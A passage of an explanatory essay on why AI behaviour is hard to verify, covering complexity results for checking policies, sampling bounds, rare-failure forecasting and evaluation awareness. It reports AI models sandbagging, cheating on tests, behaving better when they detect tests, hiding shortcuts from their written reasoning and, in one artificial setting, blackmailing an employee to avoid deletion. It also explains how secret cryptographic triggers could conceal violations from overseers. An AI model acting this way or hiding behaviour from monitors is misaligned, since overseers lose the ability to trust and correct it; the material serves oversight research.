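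Real AI systems have limited computing power, so Pfau and Irving propose restricting Bob to rules that a short prompt can express. Bob could then ignore trivial differences, such as the names of variables, and training might need far fewer steps. This adds the assumption that short prompts can pick out every kind of harmful output. Alice and Bob must also not share a harmful goal, because if they did, they could cooperate to avoid exploring outputs that would work against it.

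A commenter objected that the game might make a well-behaved Alice behave worse. If Bob can label harmful outputs evil, he can also label harmless ones evil, and Alice would then have a reason to produce harmful outputs some of the time. According to the reply, harmless solutions should greatly outnumber harmful ones, so choosing evenly among all solutions would already be close to always behaving well. According to the same reply, though, the proposal probably couldn't guarantee safety where a single harmful output would be a disaster, such as a backdoor in important code.

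The commenter preferred to train the AI to stay close to what a person would have done next. This would discourage unusual choices directly, but it needs human examples and may limit the AI to roughly human ability. An experiment proposed in the reply to another comment could help settle the matter. A model would be trained to write code with security holes and would then play the game, to see whether the rate of security holes returns to normal.

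### When the AI finds nothing

An AI's report that it found no solution comes with no certificate to check. There may be no solution, the AI may have been unable to find one, or it may have held back deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging. A short proof that no solution exists would settle the question, but such a proof may not exist.

OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems to produce the October manuscripts, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). The results cover 372 of them, or about 9%. The rest were most likely too hard, but the record would look the same if the model had solved more and withheld the solutions. Often outsiders don't know how many attempts failed. When OpenAI published solutions to ten old problems in August, at a cost of under $2,000 each, Willison (2026) noted that it hadn't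 said how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without success.

An overseer learns more from an AI's failure to find a solution if she knows that one exists. For example, she can multiply 83 by 97 and ask the AI to factor 8051, or choose values for 100 variables and then write a formula that they satisfy. If she mixes such problems with real ones and the AI solves 90% of those she constructed, she has some reason to think that it would solve about 90% of similar real problems that have solutions.

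This works only if the problems she has prepared are as hard as the real ones and the AI can't tell the two apart. She may not be able to prepare a problem that hard if nobody has ever done the real task. Even when she knows the AI has missed a solution, she can't tell whether it was unable or unwilling to find it.

Training on automatic checks may not fix the problem, because a model learns nothing from tasks on which all its attempts fail. If it deliberately failed every attempt at some kind of task, training wouldn't improve its performance on that kind of task.

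An AI can also leave something out of an answer that passes. *Unexploitable search* describes an AI that gives researchers sound advice about which experiments to run but never mentions what they have overlooked. The paper distinguishes this from sandbagging because the advice still scores well. The commenter disagreed, arguing that advice that mentioned what they had overlooked would score better in a direct comparison, provided the overseer could recognise the point once she saw it. So she can detect some omissions by comparing answers, but only if at least one includes what the others leave out.

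Treating every empty answer as suspicious would also cause problems, because agents penalised for stopping have a reason to cheat instead. Zhong and colleagues gave agents the option to stop and ask for human help when they found a mistake in a task. On SWE-bench tasks with contradictory tests, this reduced cheating from 54% to 9% for OpenAI's GPT-5 and from 49% to 12% for its o3 model, though it helped much less with Claude Opus 4.1. But an overseer who always accepts stopping makes it easy for a sandbagging agent to avoid tasks it could do.

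## Why does good behaviour generally lack a short certificate?

An overseer who checks one output learns whether that output is good. Before she lets a model handle a company's files, she will want to know something broader, such as that it will never delete them without permission, whatever messages it receives. This is a behaviour claim, a statement about what a policy does on every input in some range. (A policy is the rule that maps each situation to an action, and a trained model is one example.) The simplest version is:

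*For every input x of n bits, policy M does nothing forbidden on x.*

A violation is a single input on which M does something forbidden.

Suppose the overseer has a fast test for whether an action is forbidden and can inspect every part of M. Then the only possible obstacle is the lack of a short certificate. She would be worse off if she could only feed inputs to M and watch what it does, because she could test all but one of the 2ⁿ inputs and still not know whether M would take a forbidden action on the last one.

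### Safety as a formula with no solution

Let M be a circuit, a fixed arrangement of "and", "or" and "not" gates that turns input bits into output bits. Running a circuit takes about one step per gate. A neural network that runs on a digital computer and reads fixed-length inputs is equivalent to a circuit with a huge number of gates. If the network makes random choices, we can treat the random bits as part of the input.

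The question "is M free of violations?" is in coNP, because a violation proves that the answer is "no". Anyone can run M on that input and see the result. The question is also coNP-complete, which means that every question in coNP translates efficiently into one of this kind. To prove this, it is enough to translate the question "does this formula have no solution?", which is itself coNP-complete. Given any formula, build a policy that does the following:

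1. Read the input bits as true/false values for the formula's variables.
2. Work out whether each clause is true.
3. If every clause is true, delete the files. Otherwise, do nothing.

This policy has a violation exactly when the formula has a solution. The formula used earlier, (x1 or x2) and (not x1 or x3) and (not x2 or not x3), has two solutions, so its policy has two violations. Adding the clauses (not x1 or x2) and (x1 or not x2) removes both:

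| x1, x2, x3 | Policy with three clauses | Policy with five clauses | A false clause among the five |
|---|---|---|---|
| false, false, false | Does nothing | Does nothing | x1 or x2 |
| false, false, true | Does nothing | Does nothing | x1 or x2 |
| false, true, false | Deletes the files | Does nothing | x1 or not x2 |
| false, true, true | Does nothing | Does nothing | not x2 or not x3 |
| true, false, false | Does nothing | Does nothing | not x1 or x3 |
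| true, false, true | Deletes the files | Does nothing | not x1 or x2 |
| true, true, false | Does nothing | Does nothing | not x1 or x3 |
| true, true, true | Does nothing | Does nothing | not x2 or not x3 |

Eight runs are enough to prove that the policy with five clauses is safe. A policy with 100 variables and 400 clauses of three parts each needs only about 1,300 gates, so a computer can run it almost instantly. But it has 2¹⁰⁰ possible inputs, and testing them all at a billion per second would take 40 trillion years.

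Unless NP = coNP, some safe policies have no short certificate. Suppose every safe policy had a short certificate that some fast checker would accept. Anyone could then prove that a formula has no solution by building the corresponding policy and presenting its certificate. Every formula without a solution would therefore have a short proof, and NP would equal coNP.

This conclusion requires NP ≠ coNP, not just P ≠ NP. If P ≠ NP and NP = coNP, the overseer has no fast general method for deciding by herself whether a policy is safe, but every safe policy has a short proof that an AI might be able to give her.

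The conclusion is also about all policies together rather than any single one. Someone could write a checker with the fact "this particular policy is safe" built in, and that policy would then need no certificate. But the overseer wants one checker that she can trust for every policy, and whichever she chooses won't be able to confirm some safe policies from a short string. Other policies will be easy to confirm, such as the one with five clauses, whose formula has the short proof given earlier.

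### Who has to search?

Finding a violation is an FNP problem. The input is a policy M, a solution is an input x on which M does something forbidden, and one run of M checks it. In this respect it is like factoring 8051. But the overseer's position has changed, because her own side now has to do the searching:

| | Checking an output | Checking behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| What someone has to find | A solution to the task | A violation |
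| Who has to find it | The AI | The overseer and her helpers |
| If they find it | She accepts the output | She rejects the policy |
| If they don't | She has nothing to use | She still doesn't know whether the policy is safe |
| If finding were easy | She would have less need of the AI | She could check the claim herself |

We delegate factoring to an AI because it is hard, but when an overseer looks for violations, the difficulty of the search helps them go undetected. If P = NP and the algorithm were practical, she could determine whether M has any violation and, if so, construct one bit by bit. If there were none, she would know that M is safe.

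A developer can use this difficulty to hide a violation. Consider a policy that reads two whole numbers greater than 1, multiplies them, and deletes the files if the product is 8051. The input (83, 97) is a violation, and the overseer could find it. If the developer replaces 8051 with the product of two secret 300-digit primes, he still knows an input that triggers the deletion, but nobody else knows a fast way to find one. The overseer could still discover that a violation exists, because a fast primality test would show that the new number isn't prime.

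The developer could take away even that. He could have the policy scramble its input with a cryptographic function and delete the files if the result equals a stored string. If the scrambled strings are much longer than the inputs, a string chosen at random almost certainly matches no input, and the policy is safe. If the developer made the string by scrambling a secret input, the policy has a violation. With a good scrambling function, the overseer can't efficiently tell the two policies apart even though she can read all of their code. (This requires a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP, since the typical case has to be hard and not only the worst one.)

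The overseer might get help from an opponent rewarded for naming violations, which is the idea behind debate. But as with any critic, she would learn much less if the opponent named no violations than if it named one she could check.

### Exact failure rates and best actions

An overseer may accept a policy that fails very rarely. If every input is equally likely, the failure rate is the number of violations divided by 2ⁿ. For the policy with three clauses, this is 2/8, or 25%. Computing the exact rate requires counting the violations. For a circuit, this is #P-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem in #P, the class of problems that involve counting solutions. It is also at least as hard as deciding whether M is safe, because M is safe exactly when the count is zero.

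The claim that M fails on exactly a quarter of its inputs is also harder to refute than the claim that it never fails, which a single failure disproves. To show directly that the true rate is higher than a quarter, a critic would have to list failures on more than a quarter of all inputs, which for 100-bit inputs means about 3 × 10²⁹ of them. If the overseer doesn't need an exact figure, she can estimate the rate by sampling far fewer inputs.

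The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis barely affects any of this. The algorithm in Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) and OpenAI's algorithm both count a formula's solutions as well as deciding whether it has any. But translating a circuit into such a formula normally adds a variable for every gate, so a policy with 1,000 input bits and a million gates becomes a formula with about a million variables. Testing every input takes 2¹⁰⁰⁰ runs, whereas the exponent in the new bounds is only slightly below a million. Computational Complexity mentions a version of the result for computations in general, but its exponent also depends on the whole running time, not only on the input length.

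Suppose the claim is "M always chooses the best action", and anyone can quickly compute an action's score. A critic can refute this claim with one input and one better action, so it is still in coNP. But it can lack a short certificate even for a single input, as can the claim that a group of 20 people who all know one another is the largest such group in a network.

The critic's job is harder if an action's value depends on how someone responds to it. Suppose M chooses how to defend a computer system and an attacker then chooses an attack. To show that another defence has a better worst case, the critic must show that it holds up against every possible attack. This is a claim about all inputs, so even the refutation may have no short certificate.

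### Policies that keep running

A circuit runs once and stops, but an AI agent may keep notes and act repeatedly. Suppose the agent has s bits of memory, and a circuit computes each action and new memory state from the previous memory state. The behaviour claim is now that the agent, starting from blank memory, never does anything forbidden, however long it runs.

Deciding whether this is true is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of questions that an algorithm can answer using a polynomial amount of memory, with no separate limit on time. The question is in PSPACE because an overseer can simulate the agent and count its steps. The agent has only 2ˢ memory states, so after 2ˢ steps it must have repeated one and be stuck in a loop.

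Violations can now be hard to confirm too. An agent could use 100 bits of memory as a counter, add 1 at every step, and delete the files when all the bits are 1. It would do nothing wrong for about the first 10³⁰ steps. A short argument can still prove this agent unsafe without running it, because a counter that keeps going up by 1 eventually reaches all 1s. But unless NP = PSPACE, some safe agents and some unsafe agents have no short proof of which they are.

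Safe agents sometimes have a certificate called an invariant, a condition that is true at the start, stays true after every step, and rules out anything forbidden. Suppose the agent counts up from 0 in twos and deletes the files only when the counter is odd. The invariant "the last bit is 0" proves that it never deletes them. The overseer still has to confirm that every step preserves the invariant. In general this is a claim about all memory states, so it is another coNP question.

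If an agent's memory has no limit, no algorithm can decide in general whether the agent is safe. For any computer program, we can build an agent that runs the program and then deletes the files. This agent is safe exactly when the program never stops, and Turing proved that no algorithm can tell in general whether a program stops.

Longer certificates wouldn't help, because some safe agents have no certificate of any length. Suppose every safe agent had one. For any program, we could design an agent that is safe exactly when the program never stops. A computer could then run the program while trying every possible string as a certificate that the agent is safe. Eventually either the program would stop or a certificate would pass, so we would know whether the program stops. No algorithm can do this for every program.

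Rice's theorem extends the result from deleting files to every property of what a program computes, except properties that all programs have or none do. Computational Complexity's *AI and Intro Theory* (2025) compares this to neural networks, which people also study mostly through their inputs and outputs. The comparison is loose. Real computers have finite memory, so the safety of a real agent is decidable in principle. But an agent with a gigabyte of memory has 2 to the power of 8 billion possible states, so a method that might have to check them all is impractical.

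### Neural networks

Policies that delete files when a formula is true look artificial, and one might hope that neural networks are easier to check. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, addressed this for ReLU networks, a common type. Each unit in such a network adds up its weighted inputs and a constant, and outputs the total if it is positive and 0 otherwise. In other words, it computes max(0, z), where z is the total. The researchers translated formulas into these networks like this:

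1. Write true as 1 and false as 0, and replace "not x" with 1 − x.
2. For each clause, add up the values of its parts to get s, and compute 1 − max(0, 1 − s). The result is 1 if the clause is true and 0 if it is false.
3. Add up the results for all the clauses.

For the formula with three clauses, the input (1, 0, 1) gives 3, so every clause is true. For the formula with five clauses, no input of 0s and 1s gives more than 4.

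But the network also accepts fractions. At (½, ½, ½), the parts of each clause add up to 1, so all five clauses count as true and the network outputs 5. The proof therefore needs an extra condition that excludes such inputs. The paper requires max(0, ε − x) + max(0, x − 1 + ε) to lie between 0 and a small number ε. This doesn't work as printed, because the expression is in that range for every x from 0 to 1, including ½. If we instead require x − max(0, 2x − 1) to be 0, x has to be 0 or 1. With this change, the proof shows that deciding whether a ReLU network has a violation is NP-complete, so deciding whether it has none is coNP-complete.

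The difficulty arises because the units can switch between 0 and a positive output. According to *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026), if the units only output their weighted sums, the question reduces to linear programming, which computers can solve efficiently. A ReLU network also becomes linear once we specify which units are on. But 300 units have 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, on-off combinations.

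The check remains hard even when the network is narrow. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026) proves that it is still coNP-complete for ReLU networks with at most four units per layer and a single input between 0 and 1. One number is enough because its digits can encode a whole assignment. For example, if the digit 3 stands for true and 1 for false, (true, false, true) becomes 0.313 in base 4, which equals 55/64.

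Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026), in *Iterated Narrow Networks*, study what happens when such a network runs repeatedly on its own output, as a neural controller might. The complexity depends on how long the network may run and how that limit is written in the question. In binary, a limit of a million steps takes 20 digits, so a short question can be about a very long run. If the limit must be written as a million tally marks, the question is as long as the run.

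The results for transformers, the design behind most language models, follow a similar pattern. Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024), in *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, ask whether a given transformer accepts at least one text. They explain that many safety checks have this form. For instance, to verify that a transformer accepts a file only if each key has a permitted value after it, one can check whether the transformer accepts any file in which some key does not. They study encoders, which can classify a text, because nearly all such questions are undecidable for the more powerful encoder-decoder design.

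*Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) shows that the complexity is even higher for a simplified transformer in which each position attends to exactly one other. The table gives the complexity of deciding whether a violation exists. NEXP is like NP but allows exponentially long certificates and exponential time to check them. EXPSPACE contains the questions that an algorithm can answer with exponential memory.

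| Network | Limit on steps or input length | Complexity | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow ReLU network that runs repeatedly | Tally marks | NP-complete | Bournez and colleagues |
| The same | Binary digits | NEXP-complete | Bournez and colleagues |
| The same | None | Undecidable | Bournez and colleagues |
| Transformer encoder | Tally marks | NP-complete | Sälzer and colleagues |
| The same | Binary digits | NEXP-complete | Sälzer and colleagues |
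| The same, with a fixed number of bits per value | None | Decidable, but at least as hard as anything in NEXP | Sälzer and colleagues |
| Simplified transformer | None | EXPSPACE-complete | Bergsträßer and colleagues |
| Transformer encoder without that restriction | None | Undecidable | Sälzer and colleagues |

NP is provably different from both NEXP and EXPSPACE. So for the problems in the table that are complete for either class, some safe networks have no short certificate, and this conclusion does not depend on any unproved conjecture. Some unsafe networks have no short certificate either, because the violation itself may be too long.

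Bergsträßer and colleagues give an example of a small transformer that requires a long input. It accepts only texts that count from 0000 to 1111 in binary, with a letter and a separator after each number. It checks the counting by comparing each number with the one before. The 16 numbers make a text of 96 symbols. With a 20-bit counter, the text would have about 23 million symbols, but the transformer would need to be only moderately larger. The researchers then arrange such counters in rows and columns to obtain transformers of size polynomial in n whose shortest accepted text has at least 2^(2ⁿ) symbols. For n = 10, that is more than 10³⁰⁸.

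Deployed models limit the length of their input, so no one could send them such a text. The NP-complete cases are therefore the most relevant in practice, and in those cases any violation is short enough to check. *The Computational Complexity of Satisfiability in State Space Models* (2025) proves that the same question is undecidable in general for state space models, an alternative to transformers.

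### Does the argument apply to a particular trained model?

All these results are about the worst case. They show that no method can be efficient for every network, or that no system of short certificates can cover every safe network. A network produced by ordinary training might still be easy to check, and might have a short certificate that nobody has found.

*Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) shows that some networks remain hard to check exactly after random noise is added to their weights. This weakens the hope that hard networks depend on precisely tuned weights, which training is unlikely to produce. The proof builds networks from formulas where either some assignment satisfies every clause or every assignment violates at least a tenth of them. The difference between the outputs of the safe and unsafe networks grows with the number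 of clauses, so adding noise with a standard deviation of 1/2048 to every weight is very unlikely to make a safe network unsafe or the reverse. So unless every problem in NP has a fast randomised algorithm, no exact method can check all the noisy networks efficiently on average.

This means a little noise doesn't make every network easy to check. But the networks still started out as formulas, and Soltanalian writes that the theorem doesn't show that typical trained networks are hard to check. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) describes its hardness results as the strongest so far, but it also leaves open whether networks trained on real data have some structure that would avoid them.

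Experiments suggest that the behaviour of some trained networks can be checked in practice. Katz and colleagues applied their program, Reluplex, to aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 ReLU units each. One test asked whether a network's advice stays the same when the numbers in its input change by up to a given amount. For one input, Reluplex took between 24 and 239 seconds to find violations at each of the three largest amounts. For another, it proved that there were none, taking 6 seconds for the smallest amount and about four hours for the largest.

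Reluplex proves safety by dividing the problem into cases according to which units are on, and showing that none contains a violation. The record of these cases could serve as a certificate. In the worst case it would be astronomically long, but for these networks the program needed to split on far fewer than the 300 units. The researchers also tried to prove a broader claim, that small changes to the input never have a large effect anywhere in the input range, but succeeded only for small networks.

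In *AI and Intro Theory*, Fortnow treats NP-completeness as a reason to try other approaches instead of giving up. Tools for checking simpler neural networks have improved, and an annual contest compares them. But Bergsträßer and colleagues write that such tools still mostly can't handle transformers. A tool can also avoid the worst-case results by sometimes answering "don't know", as long as it never calls an unsafe network safe. Developers could help by building policies that are easy to prove safe.

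If nobody produces a certificate, the overseer can't assume that one exists just because the model came from ordinary training. Training isn't normally designed to produce hard cases, but a developer, or an AI trying to hide its misbehaviour, might create them on purpose. For example, a coding agent that can run programs could follow the rule "leave a security hole only if the request contains the two prime factors of this 600-digit number". The overseer might test the agent for years without finding a violation.

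## What can testing a sample of behaviour establish?

Deciding whether a policy is free of violations is coNP-complete, so an overseer may have to judge a model without a certificate that it is safe. She can run the model on a sample of inputs and count the failures. If she finds none, this supports the claim that failures are rare on inputs like the ones she tested, which is weaker than the claim that the model is safe.

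### The rule of three

Suppose a policy fails on a fraction p of inputs, and the overseer tests n inputs drawn at random. The chance that she sees no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is large, a clean result would take a lot of luck, so she rules out every value of p for which this chance is below 5%. The largest value left is the solution of

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

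After 10,000 trials without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is 0.0003, or about 300 failures in a million uses. This means that a policy with a higher failure rate would pass the test less than 5% of the time. The probability that this particular policy's failure rate is below 0.0003 isn't necessarily 95%, because it also depends on how likely the overseer thought that was before testing.

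The bound doesn't depend on the number of possible inputs, so sampling is practical even for a policy with 2¹⁰⁰⁰ of them. But to show that a policy will fail less than once on average in a deployment of N uses, the overseer needs 3N trials with no failures. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) notes that evaluation sets typically contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed language models process billions a day.

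### What the rule assumes

The rule assumes that the test inputs come from the same distribution as the inputs in real use. If they don't, the overseer can still get a bound, provided she knows that no input is more than k times as likely in real use as in the tests. The failure rate in real use is then at most k times the rate in the tests, so the bound becomes 3k/n. For example, if requests to tidy up files make up 1% of the tests but 20% of real use, and the two are otherwise alike, k is 20. After 10,000 trials without a failure, the bound is then 6,000 failures per million uses. An attacker who looks for the worst input can make k enormous, and if real use includes inputs that could never have come up in the tests, there may be no useful bound.

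The trials also have to be independent. If the overseer writes 100 requests and rewords each one 100 times, the policy will probably treat the rewordings alike, so her 10,000 trials are worth little more than 100 independent ones. Even if the policy passes them all, its failure rate could still be as high as about 3%.

Finally, she has to recognise failures when she sees them. If she recognises only a fraction r of them, the bound becomes 3/(rn). In ImpossibleBench, monitors that read agents' transcripts caught as little as 42% of the cheating on SWE-bench. With a monitor like that, the bound after 10,000 apparently clean trials would be 0.0007 instead of 0.0003. If she never recognises some kind of failure, no number of trials can bound its rate.

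### Forecasting rarer failures

A yes/no result wastes information, because some queries come closer to causing a failure than others. Language models choose their words partly at random, so each query has some probability of producing a given bad output. Jones and colleagues call this the query's elicitation probability, and use it to forecast failures that are too rare to show up in a test:

1. Estimate the elicitation probability p of each test query, either from the probabilities that the model assigns to words or by sampling many answers.
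2. Take the ten queries with the highest values.
3. Convert each p into the score −ln(−ln p). For the riskiest queries, this score tends to rise in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of queries.
4. Fit the line and extend it to the number of queries expected in deployment.

If the score rises in a straight line, −ln p shrinks by the same factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Suppose the factor is a half:

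| Number of queries | −ln p for the riskiest query | p for the riskiest query |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 16 | 0.00001% |
| 1,000 | 8 | 0.03% |
| 10,000 | 4 | 1.8% |
| 100,000 | 2 | 13.5% |

An overseer who sampled one answer to each of 1,000 queries would probably see nothing wrong. But among 100,000 queries, she should expect one with about a one-in-seven chance of producing the bad output each time it is asked.

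The researchers tested the method on requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. In most of these experiments, the behaviour they forecast was the model producing one specific harmful sentence. When they used 900 queries to forecast the riskiest of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sizes they tried, 72% were that close. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, which is the dangerous kind of error because it makes a model look safer than it is. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the time.

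In a smaller and more realistic experiment, the researchers sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and correctly predicted 75% of the time whether the riskiest query's elicitation probability would exceed one half. They also found that total risk can be high even when no single query is very risky, because small probabilities add up over many queries.

The largest simulated deployments were only about a thousand times the size of the test, and the method assumes that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution. It also needs the probability of failure to rise gradually from one query to the next. A policy that misbehaves only when its input contains two secret primes might have an elicitation probability of zero on every test query, which would leave no trend to extrapolate.

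*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), from the Alignment Research Center, studies how to estimate the probability that a model's output has a formal yes/no property when inputs come from a precisely specified distribution. If that probability is far below 1/n, a sample of n inputs will almost always contain no cases, whether the probability is 10⁻¹⁰ or 10⁻²⁰. Importance sampling addresses this by drawing more of the inputs likely to produce the rare output, then correcting for the oversampling. If it makes an input 1,000 times as common, each case found with that input counts as a thousandth of a case. In experiments on small language models, importance sampling worked better than extrapolating from the models' internal scores, and both worked better than plain sampling.

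A follow-up, *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026), aims to estimate probabilities such as 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁹ in stages. Suppose one input in ten reaches some score, one in ten of those reaches a higher score, and so on. After six stages the probability is 10⁻⁶, but each stage only requires measuring a one-in-ten event. In both papers the behaviour is the model choosing one particular token (a word or part of a word), which a computer can recognise without error, but an overseer has no such test for misleading advice.

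### A policy can react to the test

The pair (83, 97) doesn't change when someone checks it, but a policy's behaviour can, because its input may contain signs of a test. A policy could behave well whenever its input looks like a test and delete the files otherwise. If it recognises every test, it will pass them all. The overseer's bound of 3/n is then correct for tests but doesn't limit how often the policy deletes the files in real use.

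If the policy recognises only some of the tests, the others still provide evidence. Suppose it recognises 9,000 out of 10,000. The remaining 1,000 give a bound of 0.003 for inputs that it doesn't take for tests, provided that those 1,000 resemble real use. They may not, since the tests that the policy fails to recognise could be the ones that give it the least incentive to misbehave.

Under standard cryptographic assumptions, a dishonest developer could give a model hidden behaviour that no efficient test would find.

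### Can models recognise a test?

Researchers call this ability evaluation awareness. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured it by showing 12 models transcripts of 413 evaluations and 333 real uses. After each transcript, the model answered up to five questions, such as whether the user seemed to have a genuine need or to be assessing the model. The researchers chose the questions separately for each model, because questions that worked well for one could work badly for another.

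The models' scores are AUROCs, where AUROC is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen evaluation as more like an evaluation than a randomly chosen real use. Guessing gives 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, with Claude Opus 4.6 highest, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than its predecessors. These scores may partly reflect writing style. In a separate experiment, every model rated transcripts written by Claude Opus 4.5 as the most like real use, and the writer's identity explained 11% of the variation in the answers.

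Li and colleagues treat their scores as an upper bound on awareness, because a model that can't recognise a test when asked is unlikely to do so unprompted. This assumes the models answered honestly, which nobody has tested. The scores also don't show whether a model thinks about tests while working or changes its behaviour because of them.

To find out what models do unprompted, researchers can look for comments about tests in their written reasoning. According to *The Evaluation Differential* (2026), Anthropic found such comments in about 9% of transcripts from one alignment evaluation of Claude Opus 4.7. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that they were extremely rare in its own tests. These results are lower bounds on how often models notice tests, since a model can notice one without writing that it has.

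Anthropic has also looked for signs that a model thinks it is being tested but doesn't write this down. For each transcript in an automated audit, an investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity looked for such signs. A judge then scored each transcript from 1 to 10, where 6 or more meant that the signs were connected to a concrete choice the model made. Claude Mythos 5.2 scored at least 6 on 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. These figures come from the Mythos 5.2 system card (the developer's report on its testing), as described in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026). The post criticises the card for giving almost no estimate of how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

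Researchers can also train a model to leave a visible mark when it thinks it is being tested. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes a model trained to add type hints, which are optional notes in Python code, during evaluations but not in deployment. The hints can show that the model has recognised a test even when its reasoning never mentions one.

### How awareness changes behaviour

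The simplest experiment is to tell the model that it is being tested. peralice added one line to a task with a tempting shortcut, saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. An overseer who tested Fable 5.2 only with the extra line would have underestimated its cheating on the original task by a factor of almost five. This is a tentative result from one task.

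Researchers can also try to suppress a model's awareness of being tested. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* cites an Anthropic experiment that altered Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal activity so that the model mentioned tests less often. In some cases this increased misbehaviour in scenarios designed to elicit it.

Google DeepMind's *models may behave worse when eval aware* shows that models don't always behave better when they know they are being tested, so test results can't be relied on even as a lower bound on misbehaviour in real use. The researchers ran Gemini in three artificial settings. In the first, it had 15 attempts to guess a number between 1 and 1,024, with feedback that was wrong 30% of the time, and it could cheat by opening the file that contained the answer. In the second, it could falsify data to meet a target, and in the third, it could blackmail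 an employee who was about to delete it.

Gemini behaved better than usual when it thought the situation was a safety test or a trap, and worse when it thought the situation was a puzzle or a role-play without real consequences. The researchers note that they haven't shown that these beliefs caused the behaviour. But if Gemini blackmails a fictional employee because it thinks it is playing a game, the test could overstate how often it would blackmail someone in real use.

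These problems have already led one outside evaluator to decline to give an alignment assessment of a frontier model. The model commented on being in a test so often that the evaluator considered the results unreliable (*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, 2026).

### When written reasoning stops matching behaviour

An overseer can also read a model's written reasoning, which may reveal a shortcut that the final answer hides. This helps only if the model keeps writing about its shortcuts. In October 2026, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* described a small training run in which a penalty for shortcuts had accidentally applied to the written reasoning as well (quoted in Cheng, 2026, *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*). The run didn't contribute to any production model.

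During training, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features of its solutions that suggest shortcuts became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the penalty could no longer affect the reasoning, mentions stayed roughly constant, which suggests the penalty caused the drop in mentions.

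An overseer who counted mentions of shortcuts would have thought the model was improving, even though the share of shortcuts she missed would have risen from about one in nine at the start to more than one in three by the end. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, give the run as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. Avoiding such penalties may not be enough to keep reasoning informative. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening.

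### When single failures are tolerable

An overseer doesn't always need to know in advance that failures are rare. In the 2021 post *Low-stakes alignment*, Paul Christiano considers settings where no small group of decisions matters much. An overseer in such a setting can deploy a model, keep checking samples of its work, and retrain it when she finds mistakes. Christiano uses this setting to separate the problem of finding a good training objective from the problem of making sure a model pursues it reliably in every situation.

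Suppose she inspects one use in every 100, chosen at random, and recognises every failure she inspects. She then has a 1% chance of catching each failure, so the first one she catches is, on average, the policy's 100th. The failure rate affects only how long it takes to reach that number. If she inspects a fraction s of uses and recognises a fraction r of the failures in them, the average is 1/(sr). At $5 per failure, 100 failures cost $500, plus the cost of any that happen while she retrains the model. The same procedure would be reckless if a single failure could bankrupt the company.

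Sampling real use also removes the difference between tests and deployment. A policy that behaves well only when it expects an inspection has to behave well all the time, unless it can predict which uses the overseer will inspect.

Theorists measure this kind of continual learning by its regret, which is how much worse a series of models does in total than the best single model would have done in hindsight. For convex problems, where training can't get stuck in a poor solution, some methods have regret that grows only like √T over T decisions. The average regret per decision then shrinks like 1/√T, so it falls by a factor of ten when T grows from 10,000 to a million. Training a neural network isn't a convex problem, so this guarantee doesn't carry over directly. Even where the guarantee holds, it allows a few terrible decisions, so the argument works only when the stakes are low.

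Continued sampling and retraining can replace a certificate only if:

- the overseer can tolerate all the harm that the policy could do before she has retrained it;
- the policy can't predict her inspections;
- she recognises failures, which may depend on spot-checks of human judgements;
- retraining removes the failures instead of hiding them, and the policy can't interfere with it.

Google's training run is a warning about the last condition, since the penalty reduced the mentions of shortcuts without reducing the shortcuts.

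The first condition is hard to judge if harm builds up over many steps. *low vs high stakes alignment*, a set of personal notes on Christiano's argument, describes a hypothetical catastrophe with 100 preconditions, none of which is harmful by itself. An overseer could inspect every step and record no failures until all 100 were in place. Counting each precondition as a harm, as the notes suggest, might make the setting low-stakes again, but the overseer would have to know the preconditions before the catastrophe happened.

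## Can debate and interactive proofs check what a certificate cannot?

Unless NP = coNP, some safe policies have no short certificate. This limit applies to an overseer who only receives a string and checks it. If she can ask randomly chosen questions, an AI can convince her of claims that no short certificate proves.

### Interactive proofs

An interactive proof is an exchange in which a weak verifier questions a strong, untrusted prover before accepting a claim. The verifier runs in polynomial time and may make random choices. It has to meet the same two conditions as a certificate, except that each now allows a small chance of error:

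- Completeness: if the claim is true, an honest prover can get the verifier to accept it with high probability.
- Soundness: if the claim is false, no prover can get her to accept it with more than a small probability, however much computing power it has.

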